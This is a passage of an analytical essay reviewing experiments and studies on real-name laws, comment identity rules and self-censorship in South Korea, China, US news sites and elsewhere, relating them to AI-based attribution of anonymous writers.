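People who hear a distorted opinion can sometimes correct for it. Suppose every student adds two points to their real level of agreement when speaking in public. A listener who knows this can subtract two, much as an employer may discount a glowing reference. The students would be misrepresenting themselves, but the listener could still work out their real views.

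Listeners can no longer correct for the distortion if some people distort their opinions more than others. If only the nervous students add two points, a public 6 could come from a student whose real opinion is a 6 or from a nervous student whose real opinion is a 4, and even a well-informed listener can't tell which. Braghieri calls this "scrambling" and distinguishes it from "pooling", in which people with different opinions all state the same acceptable one.

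To measure how much information was lost, Braghieri needed evidence of the students' real opinions. Before dividing them into groups, he asked about their political views and how much of a possible $100 prize they would give to an organization that helps women who have experienced sexual harassment. Two weeks after the experiment, he invited them to sign an anonymous petition for compulsory harassment training. He then calculated how well the survey answers predicted these things, using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one fact reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information was 25 to 50 percent lower for the public answers.

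Braghieri (2024) published the final version of this research in the *American Economic Review*. According to Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, that version covered a second campus, in San Diego, and put the loss at 30 to 50 percent.

Real listeners lose more information than this because they don't correct properly for social pressure. In the first version of the study, other students guessed the average shift fairly well, but most didn't realize that it depended on political ideology. More of them wrongly thought that white and male students were hiding their views the most. In the published version, students who weren't reminded of social pressure tended to take their classmates' public statements at face value. Mistakes like these could start a spiral of silence.

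AI attribution could cause similar losses elsewhere. Being identified would harm some people far more than others. A nurse who supports a family might praise her hospital's management out of fear, while a colleague about to retire praises it sincerely, and a reader couldn't tell which praise was sincere. A director who used AI to identify critics might then know less about the hospital than before.

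The participants were students at a liberal university who faced only a vague hint of exposure, so the size of the effect may not apply elsewhere. Braghieri also points out that he measured only the harms of social pressure, not its benefits. For example, classmates may have preferred not to hear some of the opinions students kept to themselves.

### An unpopular donation

In *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin offered people a bonus for authorizing a donation to an anti-immigration organization. Fiorin reports in his dissertation that people who expected the surveyor to see their decision were significantly less likely to accept than people who expected it to be anonymous. Some were therefore willing to give up money to avoid looking intolerant to a surveyor they would never meet.

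Opponents of prejudice might call this effect an improvement in behavior. But it disappeared when people came to think Donald Trump was more popular, either because the researchers had told them about his support or because he had just won the 2016 election. Private and public decisions then looked the same.

In a second experiment, participants judged someone less harshly for publicly expressing a view they disagreed with if most people around that person shared it. They were not more lenient toward people who held the view privately. Observation may have lost its effect because people expect to be judged less harshly for voicing an opinion once it seems normal.

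This may be the most important experiment for Ellison's and Zuckerberg's claim. Being observed made people act on what they thought others would accept, which changed within weeks. Identification should therefore discourage racist abuse where people expect others to condemn it, but discourage it much less where they expect approval. On a campus, in a party or in a country where an unpopular minority is the usual target, identification could discourage people from defending that minority.

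### When the observer is an algorithm

In all of these experiments, the expected audience was human or an agency run by humans. People may react differently to software. Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek tested this in four experiments, published in 2024, that compared monitoring by an algorithm with monitoring by a person. In two of them, participants came up with ideas while supposedly being monitored, and those assigned to the algorithm criticized the surveillance more and performed worse. In the other two, participants recalled being monitored or imagined working in a call center, and those who thought of an algorithm reported a stronger intention to resist.

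Only the first two experiments measured what people did, and thinking up ideas for a researcher carries none of the risks of criticizing an employer. The participants also knew the algorithm was monitoring them. Schlund and Zitek did not test the situation AI attribution creates, in which someone writes anonymously and software might identify them months later.

Schlund and Zitek's results are still evidence against the hope that people will mind automated surveillance less because no human is looking. People's reactions depended partly on the purpose of the monitoring. When the researchers described the algorithm's monitoring as a way to help workers develop instead of a way to evaluate them, people felt they had more freedom and were less inclined to resist. Ellison's system would be hard to describe that way, since its purpose is to report people who misbehave.

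## Real-name laws in South Korea and China

Unlike participants in laboratory experiments, South Koreans sometimes risked prison for a rude comment. From 2007 to 2012, a law also required them to prove their identity before posting on the country's main websites. China adopted a similar rule in 2012.

### How the Korean law worked

South Korea first applied real-name rules to election-related forums. From 2005, people had to verify their identity before posting there, after rumors and personal attacks had spread online during the 2002 presidential campaign, according to Cho and Kim's *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (2012). Caragliano's *Real Names and Responsible Speech* traces the rule to a 2004 amendment and adds that incumbent politicians worried about how unregulated online speech would affect their election results.

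Support for a wider law grew after a woman refused to clean up her dog's mess on the subway in 2005. A witness posted photographs of her, and within days strangers had identified her and were asking about her parents. Cho (2013), in *Real Name Verification Law on the Internet*, says the case turned public feeling in favor of verification. The case was a questionable argument for identifying people, since much of the harm came from strangers identifying her.

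In July 2007 South Korea extended the requirement to portals and video sites with more than 300,000 visitors a day and to news sites with more than 200,000. In 2009, after several celebrity suicides that people blamed on online slander, the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site. The number of sites under the law rose from 37 in 2008 to 153 in 2009.

Before posting, users typically entered their name and national registration number, which a credit-rating agency checked. The site had to keep the record for as long as the post stayed up and for six months after it came down. A site that disobeyed the regulator could be fined up to 30 million won, or roughly $30,000. Online libel carried up to three years in prison.

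The law didn't require sites to display real names, and most continued to show nicknames, so commenters became easier to trace without being identified to other readers. This makes the law the closest precedent for AI attribution, since a commenter unmasked by a model also keeps her nickname on the page. Greece is planning a similar system of verified identities behind some pseudonyms, according to Oliver (2026), in *Brickbat*.

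Under South Korea's real-name law, a commenter knew when she posted that the site had her name, and normally only the site, the authorities or someone suing her had access to it. With AI, anyone can try to identify her, and she may never find out.

The law also changed less than it seems. Cho and Kim mention in a footnote that most large Korean sites already checked registration numbers at sign-up, so existing users had nothing new to do in July 2007. For them, the main change was probably a public reminder that the authorities could trace them.

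### The data theft and the court ruling

People could avoid the law fairly easily. In 2009, Google refused to verify YouTube users and instead switched off uploads and comments for visitors from South Korea. Users got them back by changing their country setting. The regulator decided not to punish Google, and Korean companies complained that they were paying for a system their foreign competitor could ignore.

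People still criticized the government under the law, but one critic's case showed that they risked prosecution. Park Dae-sung, writing as "Minerva", posted nearly 300 entries on a forum run by the portal Daum, attacking economic policy and predicting the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers. After his arrest, prosecutors said his posts had cost the country billions of dollars and sought up to five years in prison. A court acquitted him in April 2009. Schauer thought this kind of risk would deter lawful speech.

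In July 2011, hackers stole the names, phone numbers and email addresses of about 35 million users of the sites Nate and Cyworld, more than half of South Korea's population. The following month, Index on Censorship reported that the government would go ahead with plans to scrap the real-name system. The law may not be entirely to blame for the theft, since large sites had collected identity data before 2007, but it forced sites to keep such data.

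The Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously struck down the law on August 23, 2012. The judges accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim and that verification was a suitable way to pursue it. But they wrote that the law "treats citizens as if they are all potential wrongdoers", and they objected that the state had less intrusive options. Police could trace offenders through their internet addresses, sites could take down illegal posts, and victims could sue.

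The court also doubted that the public gained much. Users were moving to foreign sites and to social networks, which the law didn't cover, and the regulator's own research showed no significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts. People who were unsure what the law prohibited would probably not comment once they had to supply a name and registration number. Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a number couldn't comment at all.

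AI makes it easier to trace an offender after the fact, which strengthens the court's argument that a register of everyone is unnecessary. But it also lets people trace commenters who have committed no offense. Moving to a foreign site would offer less protection, because AI can analyze posts there too.

In its *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021), the court struck down the older election rule because people would censor themselves for fear of political retaliation. Three justices dissented, arguing that commenters remained anonymous because their posts displayed only a verification mark. They accepted that the rule had some chilling effect, but only to the extent that election officials could request the data. In the *Case on Identity Verification System on Message Boards of Public Institutions* (2022), the court upheld identity checks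 on message boards run by public bodies, with four justices dissenting.

Real-name verification may return to South Korean elections. A bill from February 2026 would make platforms verify users' nationality and block most foreigners from commenting on politics during campaigns. Open Net Korea, a civil liberties group, calls this a de facto revival of the old system in *Legislation Driven by Anti-Foreigner Sentiment in the Name of Elections* (2026), because Koreans would also have to prove their nationality.

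### Whether abuse fell

Cho and Kim carried out the main study of the 2007 law. They collected 2,024,274 posts written between 2005 and 2010 on a leading portal's political forum, and a smaller set from a newspaper forum that already displayed real names. They counted posts with any of 34 swear words, and posts with any of 52 slanderous expressions, such as vulgar nicknames for the president. They compared the 60 days before the law with the 60 days after it, and made the same comparison for the summer of 2006, when there was no such law.

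| Portal forum | First 60 days | Next 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with swearing, 2007 | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Posts with swearing, 2006 | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Posts with slander, 2007 | 31% | about 28% |
| Posts with slander, 2006 | 29% | 33% |

Swearing fell by 1.45 percentage points, or more than a quarter. It had risen by 0.73 points in the same weeks of 2006, so the law's effect could be as large as 2.2 points if swearing would have risen by the same amount in 2007 without the law. The fall in slander is less certain. Cho and Kim report 23 percent for the period after the law, but their post counts imply about 28 percent, so the printed figure is probably a typing error.

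On the newspaper forum, swearing stayed at about 4.7 percent. This supports the idea that the law caused the fall on the portal, since people already posting under their real names had little anonymity left to lose. But it fits poorly with Zuckerberg's claim about real names. The newspaper's commenters, whose names were displayed, swore nearly as often as the portal's users did before the law, and more often than the portal's users did after it. Slander was less common on the newspaper forum, at 19 percent of posts. The forums had different readers, however, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the effect of displaying names.

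Frequent posters accounted for most of the change. People who posted at least 16 times a month wrote more than three-quarters of the portal's posts, and the share of their posts with swearing fell from 2.1 to 1.0 percent. Among people who posted twice a month, the share stayed at 13 percent. Perhaps frequent posters paid more attention to the law, or had more old posts that someone could hold against them.

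Over the six months after the law, the share of posts with swearing was still lower, at 3.3 percent compared with 5.6 percent in the six months before. But the number of posts with swearing rose from about 1,025 to 1,351 a month as the forum became much busier, probably because of the December 2007 presidential election.

### Whether people left

Cho and Kim conclude that the law did not reduce participation in the long term, but their figures leave room for doubt. In the first 60 days, the number of people posting fell by 4 percent and the number of posts by 10 percent, whereas posts had risen by more than 70 percent in the same weeks of 2006. Participation then more than doubled over six months, but an election could easily have raised it enough to hide a moderate loss.

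They also followed individual users, which helps show whether rude people became more polite or left. Of the 2,545 people who posted on the portal in the month before the law, 31 percent posted again in the month after it, compared with an equivalent figure of 37 percent for 2006. On the newspaper forum, where the law changed little, the figure rose from 43 percent in 2006 to 54 percent in 2007.

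So an unusually large share of the portal's existing users seem to have stopped posting when the law took effect, and newcomers replaced most of them. The gap is probably too large to be due to chance, though the portal's users may have been more casual in 2007 than in 2006. This is some evidence of a chilling effect that the total number of participants would not show.

The law had no visible effect on whether people who swore would do so again. Of the 199 users who swore in the month before the law, 32 percent swore again the next month, compared with 30 percent of 378 users in 2006. The fall in swearing must therefore have come from people swearing in fewer of their posts or from a change in who was posting.

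One of Cho and Kim's calculations can't show which group of users the law affected, although it appears to show the reverse of their main result, with occasional posters giving up swearing and the most frequent posters swearing more. It compares each group from 2007 with all the users from 2006 combined, and people who post constantly have more chances to swear again than people who post once, with or without the law.

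### Why the Korean studies disagree

Woo, Nah and Choi (2010) found a clearer fall in participation on a well-known community portal. After the law, people there wrote fewer posts and replies, posted from fewer internet addresses and deleted more of what they had written. Fewer people wrote more than five times a day. Cho and Kim point out that the study used a small sample and covered only ten days on either side of the law, so it may have captured a brief shock.

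Woo and colleagues also found that abuse fell in replies but not in original posts. The fall came from replies to abusive posts, while abusive replies to inoffensive posts were as common as before. If this is right, the law discouraged people from retaliating but not from starting the abuse. That would still reduce total abuse, but it would do little for someone who had provoked nobody.

The regulator found almost no change. Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012) reports that malicious comments fell from 13.9 percent of messages on internet forums in 2007 to 13.0 percent in 2008. Some reports, including a TechCrunch article that Poynter (2012) quotes, mistook this drop of 0.9 percentage points for a fall of 0.9 percent, when it was a fall of about 6 percent. Caragliano cites another study in which the share of posts that censors deleted from two major portals stayed at around 5 percent.

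Differences in measurement could explain why these results differ. Cho and Kim counted particular words, so they would miss a user who replaced a swear word with a more polite insult, but the regulator could still count that insult as malicious. The regulator also compared whole years. If people became more careful when the law was in the news and then gradually forgot it, a 60-day study would find a larger effect than an annual average.

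A later study, *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015), found more abuse on sites that verified their users. It covered 13,219 political comments on 26 news sites in the two weeks before the April 2012 general election. The government had already announced that it would repeal the law, and 21 of the sites no longer applied it. Cho and Kwon counted a comment as abusive if it contained any of 651 swear words and insulting names.

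| Commenters | Abusive comments on sites applying the law | Abusive comments on other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote 1 to 3 comments | 15.4% | 12.6% |
| Wrote 4 to 9 comments | 20.4% | 14.8% |
| Wrote 10 or more comments | 18.5% | 7.2% |
| All commenters | 18.1% | 11.5% |

Cho and Kwon suggest that verification drove away casual readers who didn't want the bother, leaving people with strong opinions who encouraged one another. This is plausible, and it would be a serious problem for real-name laws. But only five sites still applied the law, and 71 people wrote almost half of the comments on them. Those sites may have attracted angrier readers to begin with, or kept verification because they already had more abuse. The study is therefore weak evidence that verification makes people ruder, but it suggests that any benefit had faded or was too small to outweigh other differences between the sites.

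Commenters could also log in through a social media account, which let other readers click through to their profile. Abusive comments made up 10.7 percent of those from these accounts, compared with 17.0 percent of the rest. This may mean people care more about what other readers can see than about what the authorities can find out. But users chose how to log in, and someone planning to insult a candidate had good reason not to attach a personal profile. Platforms that changed their rules for everyone provide a better test.

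Together, the Korean studies suggest that traceability modestly reduced crude language, mostly in the first months, and that some existing users left. They give little reason to expect a large or lasting improvement from AI attribution. AI could have a stronger effect if it makes people feel much more exposed than a registration number did, but the fear of exposure would also affect people with something useful to say.

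### Registration on Weibo

In December 2011 the city of Beijing ordered microblog companies based there to verify their users' identities. The order covered Sina Weibo, the most popular Chinese equivalent of Twitter, and took effect on March 16, 2012. As in South Korea, users could keep their nicknames. But the Chinese government censored political criticism, so identification could expose users to punishment for a much wider range of speech than in South Korea.

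The rule hardly worked at first. Only about 19 million of Weibo's 300 million users had registered by the deadline, according to Caragliano. Sina blocked some functions for the rest but restored them a few days later. GISWatch reports that Sina's chief executive had said in February that more than 40 percent of new users were failing verification, and had warned that the requirement could reduce activity. A company that earns money from active users therefore has a reason to enforce such a rule leniently. *Managing the micro-self*, a study with 22 interviews of users and Weibo editors, also emphasizes how internet companies mediated between the state and users.

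*Assessing Censorship on Microblogs in China* (Fu, Chan and Chau, 2013) looked for a chilling effect among 166,725 Weibo users, all of whom had posted at least once in the 99 days before the real-name rule. Most of the accounts it tracked had at least 1,000 followers. Total posting dipped for about a month after the rule and then recovered, but the dip was not statistically significant.

However, 57,155 of these users, or 34 percent, posted nothing in the 99 days after the rule. Users who gave a location in mainland China had about twice the odds of stopping as those who listed Hong Kong, Taiwan, Macau or elsewhere. The researchers then matched 3,000 users who stopped with 3,000 similar users who continued. Before the rule, those who stopped had used more political terms, such as "democracy", "National People's Congress" and the name of a police chief at the center of a political scandal.

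Registration would produce this pattern if it silenced people who wrote about politics but left the total number of posts almost unchanged. But there are other explanations. The party had removed a senior politician, Bo Xilai, from his post the day before the rule took effect, and censorship probably increased as a result. Fu and colleagues also don't report how many users stop posting over a normal 99 days, so the rule may explain only a small part of the 34 percent.

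A further doubt is that the two groups may have differed partly in when they posted, as well as in what they cared about. Those who stopped were also more likely to have mentioned Valentine's Day, Women's Day and White Day, a romantic holiday on March 14. These have little to do with politics, but they all fall in the weeks just before the rule, as does the annual meeting of China's national legislature, which produced the most distinctive term. Terms such as "Cultural Revolution" are harder to explain by timing, so the evidence still leans weakly toward a selective chilling effect.

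### Better information about shares

Registration seems to have worked better where people were discussing money. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compares China's two most popular investment platforms, which began verifying real names at different times after the Cybersecurity Law passed. Information quality on the platform that verified its users first improved relative to the other's.

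The improvement came from people who stayed, mainly very active users who became more careful about what they posted. The study found no sign that self-censorship made information worse among other users. It is good evidence that identification improves behavior because it has a comparison platform and examines something more useful than politeness.

It may not apply to politics, though. Most people would agree that fewer false rumors about companies would be better, because they can cost other investors money and their authors may be trying to manipulate the share price. Accurate information about a company is also usually safe to post, but accurate information about a corrupt official may not be. A user who became "more prudent" about posting it would keep valuable information from everyone else.

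### Later Chinese rules

China has since made more information about users available to both readers and the state. In 2022 Weibo and other platforms began to display each user's province or country, based on the user's internet address. This reveals much less than a name, but it lets readers dismiss critics of a local government as outsiders if they live far away.

In July 2025 China's government introduced a voluntary national internet ID. A user proves her identity to a state service, which gives her a code to use on platforms in place of her name and identity number. Companies then need to hold less personal data, which should make a data theft like the one in South Korea less damaging. But the service could also make it easier for the state to link a person's accounts across platforms without asking each company who she is.

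## Changes of identity rules on news sites and platforms

The South Korean and Chinese rules mainly changed what the authorities could find out about commenters. Websites that set their own rules have also changed how easily commenters can switch names and how much other readers can learn about them. The best-studied case is the Huffington Post, an American news site that changed its rules twice in about six months.

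### Two changes at the Huffington Post

Until December 2013, people could comment on the Huffington Post under any name and open as many accounts as they liked, so someone blocked for abuse could return within minutes under another name. The site then made commenters authenticate their accounts through Facebook. Readers still saw only a chosen name, but a blocked user now needed a new Facebook account to come back. In June 2014 the site switched to Facebook's commenting system, and comments began to appear beside the writer's Facebook name and picture.

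| Period | What readers saw | What a new identity required | Quality of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to December 2013 | Any chosen name | Almost nothing | Lowest |
| December 2013 to June 2014 | Any chosen name | A new Facebook account | Highest |
| From June 2014 | Facebook name and picture | A new Facebook account | In between |

Moore and colleagues collected more than 45 million comments on over 50,000 articles from January 2013 to early 2015. They averaged each user's comments by month and dropped any month in which a user had written fewer than three. This left about 43.6 million comments by 336,574 users.

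Nobody could read that many comments, so the researchers had software count certain kinds of words and combine the counts into a score for "cognitive complexity". The idea comes from psychology. People who see several sides of a problem, and connections between them, tend to use words like "because" and "perhaps", while people with rigid opinions prefer words like "absolutely". The formula is:

complexity = Z(long words) + Z(causation) + Z(insight) + Z(discrepancy) + Z(inhibition) + Z(tentative) + Z(inclusive) − Z(exclusive) − Z(negation) − Z(certainty)

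Long words have six or more letters. The next six categories include "because", "believe", "should", "obstacle", "perhaps" and "and", respectively. The last three, which lower the score, include "except", "not" and "absolutely", respectively. Each Z is how many standard deviations a comment is above or below average for that kind of word. For example, if causation words make up 1 percent of the average comment, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a comment with 5 percent has a Z of +2 for causation.

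In earlier research, these scores agreed well with human judgments of how far speakers justified their claims. But the software ignores the order and meaning of words. "Perhaps the author should resign, because I believe she is an imbecile" would score high because it contains four of the favored words and several long ones. "No, that is not true, except in Ohio" would score low, though it might be more useful. The score also can't show whether a reason is true, or whether commenters respected one another or answered the other side.

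### How much the comments improved

Average complexity rose by about 0.6 points after the first change. To find out whether individual users had changed how they wrote or the mix of users had changed, Moore and colleagues looked at the 47,657 users who had posted both before and after it. Among them, complexity jumped by 0.24 points and then continued to rise slightly.

The researchers treat these two figures as similar and conclude that a change in who was commenting explains little of the improvement. But 0.24 is less than half of 0.6, so the departure of some commenters could explain a good part of the overall rise. The figures aren't strictly comparable, though, because 0.24 counts only the immediate jump.

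The increase of 0.24 is also small. The score is the sum of ten parts, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the parts were unrelated, the total would have a standard deviation of about 3.2, and a typical comment after the change would be more complex than about 53 percent of those before it. For comparison, Moore and colleagues cite a gap of 0.32 points between government and opposition speakers in the Swiss parliament, and a drop of more than 2 points when US Supreme Court justices write dissents.

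Civility also improved. *Online anonymity* (Moore, 2021) reports that swearing and offensive terms fell significantly after the first change. Some of the worst offenders left, but the language of people who stayed also became cleaner. This is good evidence that individuals changed their behavior, which the Korean studies mostly failed to show.

The researchers also presented results on insults at a 2016 conference. *The Impact of Commenting Systems on Civility* (Bruns, 2016), a set of notes on the presentation, reports that comments were most civil in the second phase and became less civil again under Facebook names. Women received more of the insults, and insults aimed at women fell by more than the average in the second phase. An earlier paper, *Talking Politics Online* (Fredheim and Moore, 2015), found that commenters also gave reasons much more often in the second phase than in the other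 two. It covers the same site and period, so it adds little independent support.

The number of people commenting fell sharply, and in 2014 and 2015 the site carried only a fraction of its 2013 comments. Moore and colleagues count this partly as a success because the first change removed fake accounts. But Poynter (2014) reported that real users were leaving too, angry that the site had not exempted existing members, as they had expected it to. The first change therefore also hurt real users, especially those who did not want Facebook involved in what they wrote about politics.

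### Whether real names caused the later fall

Complexity fell after the second change, though Moore says it stayed above its level in the first phase. The move to Facebook changed more than names, so the fall may not be due to real names. Comments could now appear on the commenter's own Facebook page, in front of friends, relatives and colleagues. Moore and colleagues think this new audience is a plausible explanation, because people may avoid arguments with those they know. They cite research that found people were 80 percent less likely to justify their opinions on Facebook than on news sites.

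They also acknowledge that moderators may have worked harder on the politics section during the second phase. No part of the site kept the old rules, so the study had no comparison group.

The sample gives another reason to doubt that real names made comments less complex. The researchers could match Facebook accounts to earlier Huffington Post accounts for only 8,805 users, who had already chosen to show their Facebook avatar on the site. These users had apparently been commenting under their Facebook identity already, so the second change revealed little more about them to other readers. Their comments still became less complex, probably because of something else about the move, such as the wider audience, the layout or the way other people were now writing.

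A similar change at TechCrunch, a technology news site, helps distinguish between these explanations. In March 2011 it replaced its Disqus comment system with Facebook's. In *The Impact of Anonymity in Online Communities*, Omernick and Sood compared 194,835 comments posted before the change with 295,495 posted after. Swearing and angry words became less common, but the comments also became simpler, and the average sentence shrank from 18.3 words to 15.5. The share of articles without any comments rose from 14 to 21 percent, although the site was also publishing many more articles. According to Poynter, TechCrunch asked its readers after a week whether the comments had become "overly sycophantic".

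The older TechCrunch comments allow a comparison within a single system, because Disqus let people choose how to appear. About 53 percent of comments were anonymous, 40 percent came from pseudonymous accounts and 7 percent carried a Facebook name. Pseudonymous users wrote more complex text than either other group. They also swore significantly less than anonymous users, but Omernick and Sood found no significant difference in swearing between pseudonymous and named users.

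Because people chose their own category, the difference may partly reflect what kind of person opens an account. But layout and audience can't explain it, and it fits well with what happened after the Huffington Post's first change. On both sites, comments were better when people didn't use throwaway names, and displaying real names probably added little.

### Newspapers that required names

Other studies seem to support real names much more strongly. For *Civility, Anonymity and the Breakdown of a New Public Sphere*, Santana collected more than 22,000 comments from over a dozen American newspapers between 2010 and 2012. In a sample of 900 comments on immigration stories, 53.3 percent of those from newspapers that allowed anonymity were uncivil, compared with 28.7 percent of those from newspapers that did not.

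Commenters' opinions differed much less between the two kinds of site than their language did. On both, most commenters supported tough immigration laws and directed emotional comments at Latinos, but on the sites that banned anonymity they mostly used civil language. Politer language still has some value for the people it is about, but it is a smaller gain than Mill hoped for when he argued that people who must answer for their opinions will reconsider them.

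In *Civility 2.0* (2014), Ian Rowe compared comments on the *Washington Post*'s website, where people could hide their names, with comments on the same stories on its Facebook page. The website comments were significantly more likely to be uncivil, and their incivility was more often aimed at other commenters. But in a separate study of the same two forums, Rowe found that the quality of deliberation was higher on the website. TechCrunch's move to Facebook similarly made comments politer but simpler.

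Both of these comparisons involve different groups of people, which could matter a lot. Suppose 100 people each write one comment on a site that allows anonymity. Of these, 62 are hotheads, whose comments are uncivil 80 percent of the time, and 38 are calmer people, whose comments are uncivil 10 percent of the time. About 53 of the 100 comments will be uncivil. Now suppose the site requires real names and 48 of the hotheads leave. The remaining 52 people will write about 15 uncivil comments, or 29 percent. The uncivil share has fallen from 53 to 29 percent, almost exactly matching Santana's figures, although nobody has become more polite.

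People who receive abuse might still welcome this. But abusive commenters could move to another site, so a law that applied the same rule everywhere might not have the same effect.

The sites may also have differed in other ways. Knustad and Johansson (2021) write in *Anonymity and Inhibition in Newspaper Comments* that Santana used only three newspapers to represent anonymity, so lax moderation at one of them could have affected the result considerably. They add that Facebook users can comment without opening the article, and that some people on the *Washington Post*'s website used their real names.

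Knustad and Johansson avoided some of these problems by comparing named and anonymous commenters on the same articles. They took 1,400 comments from the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*, both of which let users choose a real name or a pseudonym. Two people classified every comment without knowing whether it was anonymous. They judged 30.7 percent of the anonymous comments toxic, compared with 20.5 percent of the named ones.

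This gap is less than half the size of Santana's. When Knustad and Johansson adjusted for differences between newspapers, dates and individual commenters, the odds that a comment was toxic were 1.45 times as high for anonymous commenters as for named ones, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Only 219 of the comments were by named people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

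The newspaper mattered more. The odds that a comment was toxic were 2.6 times as high at the *Washington Post* as at the *New York Times*, although the two had similar written rules. Knustad and Johansson suspect that the *New York Times* enforced its rules more effectively, partly by using software. This supports the view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's paper that the effects of anonymity depend on moderation and on what a community considers normal.

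Santana's and Rowe's results are compatible with those from the Huffington Post. Both studies compared commenting under real names with commenting on sites where many people could use throwaway names, and neither looked separately at durable pseudonyms. The Huffington Post's comments were also better under Facebook names than under throwaway names, but they had improved before anyone had to display a real name. Someone who studied only the site's first and third phases might therefore have credited real names with that earlier improvement.

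### Petitioners who were ruder under their own names

Named commenters were slightly more aggressive than anonymous ones on the German petition site openPetition. Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, analyzed 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions posted there between 2010 and 2013. Signers had to give the site a name and address, but could choose whether the public saw their name or only a postal code. About 29 percent hid their names.

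Rost and colleagues searched the comments for 1,481 words and phrases that express insults, swearing or disgust, and found at least one in about a fifth of the comments. People who showed their names used more of these expressions, even among comments on the same petition, but the difference was tiny. On average, 100 comments contained about 37 aggressive expressions, and hiding a name was associated with roughly two or three fewer.

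The researchers attribute this to the commenters' motives. Someone who thinks a politician is corrupt may see an angry comment as deserved punishment and nothing to be ashamed of. Signing it makes the accusation more credible and earns the approval of people who agree. The results fit this explanation, since the gap was widest for petitions that were controversial or linked to a scandal, and among commenters who used words about fairness.

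If that is right, Zuckerberg's claim depends on people being ashamed of what they write. Real names should then restrain people who know they are being cruel, but not people who think they are in the right. The unpopular-donation experiment suggested something similar, since being observed no longer discouraged people once they thought their views were widely shared.

The study can't show that displaying a name makes anyone ruder. People chose whether to show their names, and the most committed supporters may have been both angrier and more eager to sign openly. Petitions also attract people who mostly agree with one another, so named commenters risk less disapproval there than on a newspaper's website. The targets were organizations rather than individuals in 96 percent of the petitions. A comment that called a deportation policy "disgusting" counted as aggression, though many people would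 consider it ordinary political criticism. The result is therefore weak evidence about the personal abuse that worries most supporters of identification.

### Comment histories on Naver and locations on X

In March 2020, Naver, South Korea's largest web portal, began showing each commenter's past comments on news articles to anyone who clicked on the commenter's profile. Users kept their nicknames and Naver collected no new information about them, but readers could now see whether someone who posted an insult did so regularly.

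Bu reports Naver's own figures in *Negative Comments Violating Naver Regulations Decreased by 63%*. The number of malicious comments Naver deleted was 63.3 percent lower in June 2020 than at the start of the year, while the total number of comments was only 0.7 percent lower. The fall in deletions can't be credited to the comment histories alone, because Naver had also let users block individual commenters from April and improved Cleanbot, its AI filter for abuse, in June. If users see fewer abusive comments, they will probably report fewer, and moderators may then delete fewer.

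Academic studies found smaller or more mixed effects. 이 and 방, in *Effects of Comment History Disclosure on Portal News Comments*, compared Naver with Daum, a rival portal. After the change, comments on Naver became longer and more positive relative to Daum's, but their quality did not change. Kim, Han and Jiang (2023), in *The impact of comment history disclosure on online comment posting behaviors*, looked for a sudden break in the number of comments and commenters when the policy began, and found that the policy reduced commenting. Naver's figures suggest that the numbers had recovered by June, though a general election in April makes these months hard to compare.

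Comment histories did not solve the problem either. *Naver suspends comments on political articles during election season* (Design Compass, March 2026) reported that Naver was closing comments on political articles during the campaign. Naver was also considering wider use of a rule that closes comments on any article where Cleanbot blocks too many.

In November 2025 the social network X began to display the country or region in which an account is based. This could expose a foreign account that poses as a local voter, but it reveals little about an ordinary user. Unlike a name or a comment history, a location doesn't make any individual answerable for what they write. The closest parallel that has been studied is Weibo's display of users' locations in China. *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (2025) found that the display didn't deter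 critics abroad and increased hostility between regions within China.

### Which property explains the gains

The durability of names is the best explanation for the improvements, but the Huffington Post study alone can't prove it. Requiring a Facebook account made names harder to replace but also made users easier to trace. Traceability might have caused part of the improvement, since South Korea's real-name law mainly raised traceability and swearing fell modestly there too.

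Three other cases suggest that lasting identities improve comments. Pseudonymous Disqus users had lasting accounts but did not have to prove who they were, and they swore less than anonymous users. On Naver, which already required a phone number to open an account, comments became more positive when nicknames began to carry a visible record. On a professional education site for the military, a ban on anonymous posts almost eliminated negative comments, and a later ban on pseudonyms had no noticeable further effect, according to a 2005 study that Omernick and Sood describe.

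Disqus's own figures showed that 61 percent of pseudonymous comments were positive, compared with 51 percent of named comments and 34 percent of anonymous ones. These figures deserve less weight because they come from a promotional article by the company, whose product allowed pseudonyms.

None of these studies randomly assigned people to durable or throwaway names, so some doubt remains about the effect of durable names, but the case for connectedness is weaker. The advantage of real names is largest when researchers compare different groups of commenters, and it shrinks when they compare people commenting on the same articles.

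If keeping the same name over time is what makes commenters behave better, revealing their real names is an inefficient way to improve a forum. A nurse who always comments as "Nightshift" already has a reputation to protect, and identifying her to her manager would mainly discourage her from posting about staffing.

AI attribution could still help a site make names more durable by recognizing banned users who return under new ones. The site might use the method that linked the two halves of Reddit users' histories, and it wouldn't need to learn or publish anyone's legal identity. But it would sometimes ban newcomers who resembled a banned user, and the same software could unmask the site's critics if its owners or a government later decided to use it that way.

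## Records and surveys of self-censorship

Self-censorship is harder to detect when someone decides not to look something up, or keeps quiet at a family dinner, than when a commenter quits a website and leaves a gap in its records. Researchers have tried to measure these less visible forms by tracking what people read and search for, and by asking them what they keep to themselves.

### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

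In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a program that collected data from American internet companies. The surveillance had been going on for years, so the main change that month was how much people knew about it.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked for a change in what people read. He found 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism terms, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", on a list the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He then added up the articles' monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, which came to more than 81 million.

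Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards, or 19 percent. A simple average can't distinguish a sudden drop from a gradual decline, so Penney also fitted an interrupted time series, a model that allows for a break at a known date:

views = b₀ + b₁ × (months since the start) + b₂ × (1 after the disclosures, 0 before) + b₃ × (months since the disclosures)

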